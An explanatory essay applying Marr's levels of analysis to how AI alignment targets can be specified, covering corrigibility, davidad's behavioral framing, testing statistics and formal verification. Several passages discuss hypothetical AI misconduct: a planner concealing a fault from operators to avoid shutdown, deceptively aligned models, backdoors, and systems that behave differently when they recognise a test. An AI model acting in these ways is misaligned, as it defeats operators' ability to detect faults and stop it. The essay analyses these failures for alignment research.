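# Marr's three levels of analysis as places to state an AI alignment target

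## Marr's three levels and three ways to word one alignment requirement

Marr's levels of analysis are three ways of describing the same information-processing system: by what it computes and why, by the procedure it follows, and by the physical parts that carry out the procedure. David Marr gave the scheme its standard form in his posthumous book *Vision* (1982). Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists still use the levels, and researchers who study artificial neural networks have adopted them too.

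Marr's levels bear on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because alignment needs a definition of success. An alignment target is the property a developer wants an AI system to have, stated clearly enough that one can ask whether the system has it. "Has human values" is too vague as it stands. The essay *How to specify an alignment target* describes three steps towards a better target: a high-level idea, a detailed specification that removes as much ambiguity as possible, and an encoding that a training process can use. Its example is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which first trained a "helpful and harmless" assistant without a written specification. In practice, crowd workers' ratings of sample answers determined what the two words meant. Anthropic later wrote a list of principles, which it called a constitution.

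Marr's levels matter most when a developer writes a specification, which can state what the system should do, the procedure it should follow, or the state of particular parts inside it. The choice of level determines what the specification can mention and what evidence could show that a system meets it.

### The cash register

Marr thought no one could understand a complex system simply by extrapolating from its smallest components. Physicists describe a gas in a bottle by its temperature and pressure rather than with an equation for each particle, and then try to show that the two descriptions agree. Marr proposed three levels of description for systems that process information and introduced them with the example of a supermarket cash register.

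The computational level covers what the cash register does and why. The register adds, mapping pairs of numbers to single numbers, so that (3, 4) goes to 7. It adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and buying nothing along with an item should cost the same as the item alone. The total should not change if the goods reach the cashier in a different order, or if the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. A shopper who buys an item and returns it for a refund should have spent zero. Marr matched these expectations to the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and concluded that these four properties together define addition, which is therefore the right operation for the job.

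The four conditions do not quite single out addition. They are the axioms of a commutative group, and other operations satisfy them too. A register that cubed each price, summed the cubes and took the cube root would meet all four, but it would charge about $1.26 for two one-dollar items. Ruling it out takes a further condition, that two one-dollar items cost two dollars. The gap does little harm to Marr's argument, since the missing condition is as obvious as the others. But it is a useful warning for anyone writing an alignment target, because a list of sensible constraints can still allow a function that nobody wants.

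The "why" half of this level is easy to overlook, but only an account of the task can show that a register is performing the wrong operation. A register that multiplied prices instead of adding them, and never made an error in doing so, would be consistent and still wrong. Marr complained that early AI researchers had treated a working program as if it were a theory of the task it performed. Often they could find out whether such a program would handle a given case only by running it. Someone who knows why a register adds can work out the correct bill for a basket that no register has processed.

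The algorithmic level covers how the inputs and outputs are represented and the steps that turn one into the other. For Marr, a representation is a formal system that makes certain information explicit. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but harder to see whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. The representation also constrains the procedure, since multiplying in Roman numerals is hard. Most cash registers use Arabic numerals, add the least significant digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. Other procedures would give the same totals, and an engineer might prefer one because it is faster or tolerates small errors in its data.

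Algorithms that serve the same purpose can still be told apart by how they fail. Marr explained that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to the limits of their performance or deprived of critical information. He and Tomaso Poggio studied stereo vision, in which the brain matches features between the two eyes' images to recover depth. Measurements of human perception convinced them that their 1976 algorithm was not the brain's and that their 1979 algorithm roughly was, although the computational theory was the same for both.

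The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. A child who adds two numbers from right to left, carrying digits, may be following the same algorithm as the wires and transistors of a cash register. Marr also described a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, to play tic-tac-toe by a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

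Marr regarded the levels as only loosely coupled, so some facts need an explanation at a particular level. The afterimage that follows a stare at a light bulb is mostly a matter of physical mechanism. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Some network in the brain presumably has two stable states, but few people would accept an explanation that left out the two plausible solid shapes the drawing can depict. Marr considered the computational level the most important of the three, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone.

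### Levels as many-to-one maps

The child and the register, or Arabic and binary addition, are cases of multiple realizability, which means that many procedures can compute one function and many mechanisms can carry out one procedure. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea by reworking Marr's scheme to study whether AI systems could be conscious. They treat each level as a set of possible states and connect the sets with two maps. The map *g* takes each mechanism to the procedure it carries out, and *h* takes each procedure to the function it computes.

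Both maps are many-to-one. For example, Python code on a laptop, C++ code on a different computer and a person sorting index cards by hand can all sort a list of names by the same method, in which case *g* sends all three to one procedure. Bubble sort, merge sort and quick sort are different methods that produce the same sorted list, so *h* sends them to one function. Fixing the mechanism also fixes the procedure and the function. Philosophers say that the coarser description supervenes on the finer one, meaning that the coarser cannot change unless the finer does. Fixing the function, however, leaves the procedure open.

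Chandaria and colleagues use multiple realizability in a modest sense. It follows from grouping finer descriptions under a coarser one and does not imply that every function could run in every material. An alignment target needs only this modest sense.

A requirement can be treated as a set of acceptable items at some level. A set of acceptable functions determines a set of acceptable procedures, which are those that *h* sends into it, and through *g* it also determines a set of acceptable mechanisms. The translation does not work upwards. If a requirement accepts one procedure and rejects another, but *h* sends both to the same function, no requirement on functions can reproduce the distinction, because any set of functions must accept both procedures or reject both.

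Two systems that give the same output on every possible input are extensionally equivalent. A behavioral requirement mentions only inputs and outputs, so it cannot distinguish between two such systems. It is the most minimal form of a computational-level target because it keeps Marr's "what" and drops his "why". The scheme of Chandaria and colleagues is minimal in the same way. They equate Marr's computational level with the input-output mapping and the system's goal, and rename it the behavioral level. *h* does not show whether the function it maps to suits the task. People who know the task have to judge that.

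They also define the critical level for consciousness as the coarsest description that still retains whatever consciousness depends on. One can similarly look for the coarsest description that still separates systems that meet an alignment requirement from those that don't. A developer who words the requirement more coarsely will accept systems that should fail, and one who words it more finely will reject systems over differences that don't matter.

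### Where the levels lie in a trained network

Developers choose a neural network's architecture, learning rule and data, and training then sets its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections between its units. Nobody chooses the trained network's algorithm in the way someone chose the register's. An analyst can therefore apply Marr's levels to either the training process or the trained network.

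In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) mostly analyze methods that a developer would choose. One example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games. Its computational-level goal is to choose actions that maximize reward, and its algorithm is Q-learning, a rule for estimating how much reward each action will eventually bring. The implementational level includes the network's architecture, the optimizer and other engineering choices. Hamrick and Mohamed then analyze DQN's visual component, a convolutional network, as a separate system. In that analysis, the convolutional architecture is the algorithm, and the processors that run it are at the implementational level. They consider this flexibility a benefit because it lets analysts examine a system in more or less detail, and they acknowledge that readers may classify the cases differently.

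Davies and Khakzar (2024) argue in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that this kind of analysis doesn't address the more interesting question of what the trained network represents and which procedure it has learned. They add that the levels apply to the trained network only trivially until someone interprets it. An analyst could otherwise call the network's vectors of numbers the representations and the whole pass from input to output the algorithm, and learn nothing. In terms of the maps, *g* is not given, and someone has to work out which procedure a given set of weights carries out.

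Much of the disagreement about trained networks concerns circuits, which are connected parts of a network that together do an identifiable job. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place artificial neurons, circuits and patterns of activity across many neurons at the implementational level, by analogy with neuroscience. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, do the same. On another reading, circuits belong to the algorithmic level because they show how the network gets its answer, and the implementational level holds only processors and memory chips. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that learn modular addition (addition that wraps round, like the hours on a clock). It identifies one abstract algorithm behind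 circuits that earlier analysts had thought different, and describes that algorithm as a computational-level solution.

An earlier version of Marr's scheme explains part of the disagreement. In the working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) distinguished four levels, including one for mechanisms between the algorithm and the hardware. Adders, multipliers and memories are mechanisms, and transistors, diodes and neurons are hardware. His example was the Fourier transform, a standard mathematical operation on signals. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use one algorithm for it, and an engineer with a laser and photographic plates will use another. *Vision* has only one level below the algorithm. A circuit in a neural network resembles a mechanism in the 1976 sense and a graphics chip resembles hardware, so in a three-level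 scheme both are candidates for the bottom level.

From here on, the implementational level means the weights, neurons, circuits and directions of one particular model. A direction is a pattern of activity across many neurons that represents a single feature. This usage follows Ku, He and their colleagues, and it leaves out the hardware for a practical reason. A checkpoint, one saved set of a model's weights, computes the same function on different processors apart from small rounding differences, so a target would gain very little by mentioning the chip. Further training, however, changes the weights and can greatly change what the system does. The algorithmic level means the representations a system uses and the steps that transform them, described so that a different network could share them. The computational level keeps Marr's full sense, including the "why".

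He et al. give an example that fits this usage well, a language model that completes sentences grammatically. The claim that the model can do this is computational. An algorithmic claim would be that the model locates the subject of the sentence, identifies whether it is singular or plural, and then finds the matching verb. An implementational claim would be that a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number.

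For a trained model, the answer to "why" can be the training objective or the developer's purpose, and the two can differ. Ku and colleagues start from the training objective, which for a language model is predicting the next word or piece of a word. They predict from this that a model will do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even where frequency ought to be irrelevant. The experiments they report support this prediction. GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. The developer's purpose was surely a correct count in both cases. An alignment target takes its "why" from the developer's purpose, while the training objective helps to explain why a model falls short of the target.

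### One requirement, worded three times

He et al. apply all three of Marr's levels to deception in AI systems. At the computational level, they ask what counts as lying for an AI system and which inputs lead to it. At the algorithmic level, they ask how a model represents the true state of the world and an intention to deceive, and how the two combine to produce an output. At the implementational level, they ask which circuits and units implement these representations. These are research questions rather than requirements, but a requirement can be worked through the levels in the same way.

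The requirement here is that people should be able to stop the system. It builds on the idea of indifference to shutdown in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, a forum post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019). Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. As the title suggests, Hubinger is interested in mechanism, and the three wordings below are illustrations, not his own. Stopping is also a natural choice because people can keep revising an alignment target only if the system permits it. *How to specify an alignment target* separates targets that people can keep revising from targets that they fix once and for all.

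At the computational level, the requirement is that *the system stops when asked, and never acts to make the request less likely or less effective.* This covers the system's actions and their effects, but not its internal workings. The computational level also includes the reason for the requirement, which is that operators may discover a fault in the system and need a way to halt it. Read literally, the requirement forbids good work, because a system that does its job well makes a stop request less likely. The reason for the requirement rules out that reading, because operators who are content with good work can still stop the system whenever they like, while operators from whom it has hidden a serious error lack the information that would lead them to stop it.

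If "to" in "acts to make" refers to a purpose, the requirement depends on something inside the system and is no longer purely behavioral. A strictly behavioral version has to be about effects. It could, for instance, forbid any action that leaves the operators less informed or less able to intervene than some baseline action would, but somebody would have to choose that baseline.

At the algorithmic level the requirement reads: *the process that ranks plans gives no credit for changing whether the request comes.* This wording assumes a learned planner, also called a mesa-optimizer, which is a trained network that internally compares possible plans against some objective. To see what "credit" means, suppose the system scores a plan by its expected value, *pS* + (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the probability of a stop request if the system follows the plan, *S* is the value of the outcome if the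 request comes, and *C* is its value if it doesn't.

Under an honest plan, the system reports a problem to the operators, who then ask for a stop half the time. The plan is worth 10 if the system continues and 0 if it stops, so its score is 5. Under a concealing plan, the system withholds the report, which lowers the plan's value by 1 in either case, and the operators never ask for a stop. This plan scores 9, so the system conceals the problem. Now suppose the system fixes *p* at 0.5 for every plan, regardless of how the plan would affect the operators. The honest plan still scores 5. The concealing plan scores half of −1 plus half of 9, which is 4, so the system reports the problem. Lowering the chance of a request no longer raises a plan's score.

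Fixing *p* is one way to meet the requirement. A developer could also adjust the values so that *S* and *C* are equal for every plan, in which case *p* drops out of the sum. The algorithmic wording thus allows a family of procedures. It also omits cases that the computational wording covers. A system that gains nothing from preventing the request might still ignore it when it arrives, or disable the switch so that the request has no effect, which would raise *S*. A full algorithmic target would need further clauses for these cases.

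At the implementational level, the requirement is: *in this checkpoint, cutting the path to the plan ranking from the named components that carry the predicted stop request changes the ranking by no more than a set tolerance.* Cutting the path means replacing its signal with a fixed value, so that the ranking no longer receives the network's prediction of whether the operators will ask for a stop. An engineer would run the checkpoint on many test situations with the path intact and again with it cut, then compare the rankings. The tolerance might be that the top plan stays the same in 99 of 100 situations. If the ranking hardly changes, the prediction had little or no influence on it along that path.

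The words "along that path" limit the requirement, because the same information could reach the ranking by a route that nobody has named. The wording applies to one checkpoint, and further training could move the computation elsewhere. It also depends on the algorithmic level for its meaning, because "predicted request" and "plan ranking" name steps in a procedure that someone has matched to parts of the network. A requirement on the numbers alone, such as that a certain weight stay below 0.2, would have no visible connection with stopping.

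The three wordings therefore pick out different sets of systems, even though they express the same intention. A system that saves its work whenever it predicts a stop request can meet the computational wording, because it does nothing to prevent the request, and it can also meet the algorithmic wording. It may well fail the implementational one, because cutting the path would change how highly it ranks the plan of saving its work. Another system's ranking might give credit for avoiding the request, but so little that other considerations outweigh it on every possible input. That system behaves exactly like one with no such credit, so only the algorithmic and implementational wordings could exclude it.

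The three wordings also suit different people. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses Marr's account to sort out what various parties need to know about an opaque system. In his example of software that assesses loan risk, a bank teller has to know the inputs and outputs, while the engineers who maintain the software have to know which internal variables turn one into the other. The choice of wording also depends on access. Ku and colleagues point out that many of the companies that build leading models do not release the weights or the training data, so outsiders can study only the models' behavior. An outside examiner can then test the computational wording directly and gather indirect evidence about the procedure from patterns of error, much as psychologists do with people. Only people with access to the weights can test the implementational wording.

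## The case for stating the target as behavior

Defenders of behavioral targets think that an outside examiner who sees only a model's inputs and outputs is at least examining the right things. An AI system affects people only through what it does, so a target that covers everything the system might do also covers every harm it might cause, whatever goes on inside it.

### Harm has to appear on some trajectory

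The alignment researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, made this argument compactly in *Reframing inner alignment* (davidad 2022). He starts from a common division of the alignment problem. Outer alignment is the problem of finding a training objective that would make a model desirable if the model pursued it. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the model to pursue that objective, which concerns the model's internals because a network trained on one objective may contain a learned planner that pursues another.

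He proposes a different division that doesn't refer to a system's internals. A policy is a rule that maps what the system has observed so far to its next action. Reward Specification is the problem of finding a score, *J*, such that any policy π whose score *J*(π) is within some margin ε of the highest possible score is acceptable. Adequate Policy Learning is the problem of finding a policy within that margin. If a developer solves both, a training process that finds a policy within the margin with probability above *p* produces an acceptable policy with probability above *p*.

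*J* covers all trajectories, including very rare ones and ones unlike anything in training. It can weight them by probability or depend only on the worst. This coverage is davidad's answer to deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well for now so that it can do something else later. He writes that if such a policy is bad, it "must concretely do bad stuff on some trajectories". *J* will count those bad outcomes, so there is no need for a special test for deceptive thoughts.

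In davidad's view, inner alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An exact digital copy of a decent person's mind could be safe even though it would contain many planners with goals of their own. A policy that sincerely pursues the right objective could remove the oxygen from the atmosphere by mistake. *J* gives a catastrophe the same low score whether malice or incompetence caused it, and davidad thinks it should.

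In his account, learned planners still help explain why Adequate Policy Learning is hard. Training estimates the score from a finite sample of situations, but the true *J* also depends on what the policy does in situations outside that sample. The policy will face different situations in deployment, and if it is capable enough to reason about the real world, it may remain skilled there while optimizing for something else. So a high score in training is weak evidence of a high *J*.

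Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that some policies very probably exploit the score, doing harm while *J* rates them as fine. If *J* relies on a learned classifier to recognize harm, for example, the classifier will label some harmful outcomes harmless, and a policy that steers towards them can score as well as a good one. One such policy is enough to support Turner's objection, because Reward Specification requires *every* policy that scores near the top to be acceptable. davidad agreed that most candidate scores have this flaw and classed it as a failure of outer alignment. He thought that avoiding it would require finding concepts that reliably pick out at least the worst outcomes inside a formal model of the world.

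This answer keeps the argument valid but leaves nearly all the difficulty in Reward Specification. In the same comments, Erik Jenner had already pointed out that the new division moves problems usually classified as inner alignment into the design of *J*. The argument shows that a sufficient behavioral target exists, but not that anyone can write it down.

### Why a detector of bad internals might fail

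If a score over behavior is enough, a check on a model's internals can only be a shortcut, and davidad considers it an unreliable one. Suppose a developer steers training with a tool that inspects a network and flags signs of a misaligned planner. If the tool flags only one of two extensionally equivalent policies, which act identically in every situation, training can produce the unflagged one. The developer then has the same harmful behavior without the warning. Davidad thinks any detector that a safety plan depends on must at least give the same result for extensionally equivalent policies.

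He also makes the point mathematically. A detector is continuous if it gives similar verdicts to policies that are close together, and Lipschitz-continuous if the difference in verdicts never exceeds a fixed multiple of the distance between the policies. When distance measures difference in behavior, extensionally equivalent policies are at distance zero, so a detector that gives them different verdicts is neither continuous nor Lipschitz-continuous.

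davidad still allows two uses of internal structure. One is to speed up a calculation whose result provably depends only on behavior. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how a network's output responds to small changes, goes through the network layer by layer, but its result for a given function is the same however a network encodes that function. The other is to search for any internal explanation of a policy's behavior that would count as misaligned, without favoring explanations that resemble the actual network.

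Jenner accepted that a perfect detector would have to respect extensional equivalence, but he did not think developers need a perfect one. On his account, a detector should bias training away from simple deceptive policies, so that the next simplest policy training finds is honest. He thought it plausible that the policies in an equivalence class are either similar in structure, in which case one detector catches them all, or so complex that training never reaches them. Commenters on a related argument by Adam Shimi similarly said that two generally intelligent systems that behave identically but reason differently are easy to imagine only if one of them is an infinite lookup table.

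The disagreement is partly about which distance between policies matters. davidad measures distance by behavior, but training moves through the space of weights in small steps, and a disguised version of a policy may be far from the original in that space. Whether optimization pressure would produce it anyway is an empirical question, and neither side offered an experiment.

### Goals as patterns of behavior

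Many fears about AI concern systems with goals. The alignment researcher Shimi argued that for safety purposes it is better to define goal-directedness by behavior, although a goal sounds like something internal. In the first version of his argument, people care about goal-directedness because they want to predict whether a system will be safe and useful, which depends only on what the system does. If goal-directedness depended on anything else, two equally safe systems could differ in it, and it would no longer predict safety.

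Commenters replied that the conclusion does not follow, because people can predict an effect from its cause even when the two are different kinds of things. Doctors define a fever by temperature alone, but they can predict one from an infection. Goals may likewise cause behavior, so a description of goals can refer to a system's internals and still help predict what the system does.

Shimi's *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* calls his earlier writing on the subject confused and defends a more modest claim. People worry about certain behaviors, such as resisting correction, but nobody can yet say precisely which ones. Defining the target by structure would not avoid the problem, since the definition would have to pick out structures that lead to those behaviors. Shimi says he is not a behaviorist, because he does not reject beliefs and desires altogether. Like the philosopher Daniel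 Dennett, he attributes them to a system based on its behavior and circumstances.

He also concedes that checking for goal-directedness probably requires knowing a system's structure, because that may be the only practical way to find out what the system will do. So a developer can hold that the target should mention only behavior and still need to look inside the network to check whether the system meets it.

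A commenter asked how a behavioral account could deal with a system that temporarily behaves differently in order to deceive. Shimi answered that the system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it. The answer works as a definition over everything the system might do, and it closely resembles davidad's point about trajectories. But it gives little comfort to an observer who has seen only the early part of one trajectory, because the harm may occur before the observer sees the system act on its goal.

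Later researchers have taken both sides on whether behavior is enough to attribute goals to an agent. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define a formal measure that works for one known objective or a class of candidates, and give algorithms for computing it. They adapt the measure from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's objective from its behavior. Arghal, Chen and colleagues, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, consider behavior an incomplete basis for attributing goals. An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and apparently aligned behavior may hide a different objective. They therefore study the agents' internal representations as well.

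### What a behavioral target can and cannot express

Behavioral targets can be much richer than a list of forbidden outputs. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes systems with three added components. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

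The simplest specifications are rules that apply to all inputs, such as a rule that a customer-service system never prints a password. Temporal logic adds order and time, so a rule can require the system to halt within two seconds of any stop request. Its probabilistic versions can limit the chance of a collision in an hour of driving. Hyperproperties compare several runs, so a lender could require that changing only an applicant's name never changes the decision. A counterfactual rule compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and could require that no patient fare worse than if the system had done nothing.

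A specification can also be an objective to pursue, although Dalrymple and colleagues insist that it have an upper limit. Once a system has fully satisfied a bounded objective, it gains nothing by pursuing it further.

Most of these rules concern outcomes rather than outputs. Without a world model, they point out, a verifier can check only relations between inputs and outputs, but whether advice harms somebody depends on facts outside the system. The rule about patients is still a computational-level target, because it mentions nothing inside the system, but it requires a description of patients, drugs and doctors. If part of that description is a neural network trained to predict the world, somebody has to work out which of its internal states represent a living human. davidad calls this task ontology identification, and thinks it is the proper use for much of the research that others direct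 at detecting bad thoughts. So a behavioral target for one network may require interpreting another.

A behavioral target cannot require a system's reports to match its internal representations. Two medical chatbots might recommend identical doses for each patient even though one of them internally represents a lower dose as better. Because they behave identically, a behavioral target must treat them alike, though only one is insincere. Dalrymple and colleagues run into this problem when they consider forbidding advice that an AI "believes" to be harmful. Verifying such a rule would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from the system, which is difficult for a black-box model.

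A developer could require accurate recommendations instead of sincere ones. A score over outcomes would penalize both chatbots if the world model includes the fact that the lower dose works better. But the developer may want an honest system because it could have medical knowledge that its overseers and their world model lack.

A behavioral target cannot require that a system act for a particular reason, but it can come close, because different reasons usually lead to different actions in some situation. For example, a system that reports its faults only because it expects an audit will stop reporting them when it has evidence that no audit is coming. A target stated as a hyperproperty, which is a condition on a set of runs rather than on each run separately, can require the same report whether or not the system expects an audit. A behavioral target cannot distinguish between reasons that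 never lead to different actions.

Finite automata are a small, exact example of this limit. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. A deterministic automaton is always in exactly one state, while a nondeterministic one can follow several possibilities at once. A nondeterministic automaton needs three states to accept exactly the strings of 0s and 1s whose second-to-last symbol is 1, and a deterministic one needs four. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* explains that a deterministic machine emulating a nondeterministic one is nondeterministic in its behavior but deterministic in its mechanism.

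Defenders of behavioral targets can reply that a difference that never affects any action never hurts anyone. This is true of a system that doesn't change. But developers often train a checkpoint further, and the result depends on its weights as well as its current behavior. Two checkpoints that give the same output for every input can therefore behave differently after the same additional training. A behavioral target must either treat the training process as part of the system, or the developer must check after every update that the system still meets the target.

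### What testing can establish

A tester can check a behavioral target by trying the system out. If the system fails in a fraction *p* of situations, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independently drawn situations is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After a run with no failures, the tester can rule out any failure rate that would have given such a run less than some small chance, usually 5%. The largest remaining rate satisfies (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

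If a system passes a thousand tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion tests with no failures, or about 4.7 billion with one failure. The tester also needs a way to judge each result, and a judge that misses half of all failures doubles the number of tests needed.

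The time this testing takes depends on what counts as one test. Ten thousand copies of a chatbot, each answering one question a second, would finish three billion questions in about three and a half days. If each test is a task that occupies an agent for a day, reaching the same bound would take more than eight million years of agent time. The failures that worry people most in long projects are therefore the hardest to bound this way.

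A clean test record can easily sound stronger than it is. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a vehicle that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. At 95% confidence, the record supports a bound of about three failures per million miles.

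These numbers apply only to the distribution the tester sampled from. Suppose a system always fails in one kind of situation, which makes up one in ten billion test inputs. Three billion tests will probably not include it, and the bound of one in a billion is correct for the test distribution. If the same situation makes up one in a thousand inputs after release, the system will fail at a million times that rate. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a mild version of this problem, in which human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them.

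Random sampling also gives no bound on the failure rate when someone chooses inputs to cause failures. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A malicious developer could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior, that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. A system that behaves differently when it recognizes a test can pass any number of tests.

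Testers can do better than blind sampling by searching actively for failures, randomly varying simulated environments, or using redundancy. If two independent safeguards each miss one failure in 32,000, both miss the same failure about once in a billion, and verifying each one takes only about 95,000 tests without a miss. The saving depends entirely on independence, which may be hard to defend for two models trained on similar data. Testing the pair together, without assuming independence, would again take three billion tests.

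### What proof can establish

A proof can cover cases that nobody has sampled. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), davidad, who set up the agency's Safeguarded AI programme, contrasts code that passes tests with code that carries a proof checked by a small trusted program. He says an AI system would find that checker much harder to fool, because the proof must hold in all cases.

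davidad names policy certificates and model checking among the ways to establish that a policy does well on *J*. A policy certificate is a guarantee about one particular policy. Take a controller that switches a heater on and off every minute, in a room that starts below 70 degrees and must never reach 90. According to the world model, the temperature rises by at most 5 degrees a minute with the heater on and never rises with it off. The policy switches the heater off whenever the temperature is 75 or more.

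The certificate is the claim that the temperature stays below 80. The temperature starts below 80. If it is below 75, it can rise at most 5 degrees in a minute, so it stays below 80. If it is 75 or above, the heater is off and the temperature cannot rise. These checks cover trajectories of any length and do not depend on how the controller works inside. If the controller is a neural network, somebody still has to prove that it switches the heater off at every temperature from 75 to 80.

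For complicated systems, finding such a certificate is much harder than checking it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, therefore proposes neural certificates, in which a trained network serves the same purpose as the number 80 here. AI searches for the certificate, and a small trusted checker decides whether it holds. An untrustworthy AI could waste people's time but could not get a false certificate accepted unless the checker had a flaw.

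Model checking goes through the states of a formal model to compute whether a policy breaks a rule, or how likely it is to. Suppose a delivery robot at a doorway gets through with probability 0.90, stays put and tries again with probability 0.09, and falls with probability 0.01. The chance *x* that it ever falls satisfies *x* = 0.01 + 0.09*x*, so *x* is about 0.011. A real model has one such equation for each state, and the number of states grows very quickly with the number of facts the model tracks. A world described by forty yes-or-no facts has more than a trillion states. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies the technique to text from language models, using a logic that can express limits on the probability of an event within a fixed number of steps.

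Both methods prove something about the world model, so a faulty heater that adds 20 degrees in a minute would invalidate the certificate above. Jenner raised this objection to davidad, arguing that a policy might detect a difference between the modeled and real environments, score well in the model and cause a disaster in reality. Jenner thought it hopeless to define the environment well enough to rule this out.

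davidad replied that the danger is roughly proportional to the error. If the model's probabilities and the real ones differ by at most 1% in total, the gap can add only about 1% to the chance of failure. He also suggested proving the rule for a whole set of models at once, so that only the distance from reality to the nearest model in the set would count.

The proportional bound does hold for any fixed policy when the error is measured over whole trajectories, but small errors per step add up over a long trajectory. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a rule proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error of one in 10,000 per step and 10,000 steps, that guarantee is only 37%. Limiting the chance of failure to one in a billion over the same period would require an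 error of about one in ten trillion per step. The error must also be small for the policy the search actually selects, and a search for high scores tends to favor policies that benefit from the model's mistakes.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. That may be right, but it would follow only that an accurate model can exist, perhaps in a form that people cannot write or audit.

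Scale is a separate obstacle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which tools try to prove or refute that a network's outputs obey a rule for all inputs in a given region. A typical problem is whether any sufficiently small change to one image can alter a classifier's answer. The benchmarks include ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and VGGNet16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The organizers still call neural network verification an open problem. The proofs also cover only a single pass through a network on inputs near chosen ones, which is far less than all trajectories.

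A correct proof about a network can fail to match what the computer does, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues tightened the 2026 rules for counterexamples because of this mismatch, but they acknowledge that cases very close to a boundary can still change with the numerical details of execution.

Researchers have obtained bounds for much larger models by asking narrower questions. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) study five language models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. For a single prompt, their method builds responses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, extending the most probable unfinished response at each step. A fixed automatic test, which they call an oracle, marks each finished response as acceptable or as a violation. If the method has found acceptable responses with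 a total probability of 60% and violations with 2%, the true probability of an acceptable response must lie between 60% and 98%. The bounds hold at every stage, so the user can stop at any time.

Such bounds are much better at showing that a prompt is risky than at showing that it is safe. If the developer requires 99% of responses to be acceptable, the 2% of violations in the example is enough to show that the prompt is risky, even though 38% of the probability remains unexplored. Certifying the prompt as safe would mean confirming acceptable responses with a total probability of 99%, which is hard for long answers because their probability is spread over a vast number of possible texts. Wadhwa and colleagues report that their method certified up to 7.6 times as many prompts as risky as a sampling-based verifier did. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts they sampled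 from were risky for every model on every task.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response to a fixed prompt. Such a bound can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. The guarantee also depends on the chosen definition of harm. Wadhwa and colleagues say that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so each evaluation has to use a substitute criterion that a program can decide.

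Proofs about ordinary software have gone further. Ammann cites an American defense research program in which formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even aboard a crewed helicopter. But the effort needed for proofs has historically grown faster than the size of the system, and Safeguarded AI is counting on AI tools to change that. The programme began in 2024 with the hope that governments and companies would agree to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026 its leaders thought timely international agreement was less likely, and they chose cybersecurity as the first application area.

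## The case for stating the target over named parts of a network

The main appeal of stating an alignment target at the implementational level, over named parts of one checkpoint, is that someone with the weights can read the value of any part of the network on any input, change it, and see how the output changes. A tester who can only run the model may need billions of trials to bound the rate of a rare failure.

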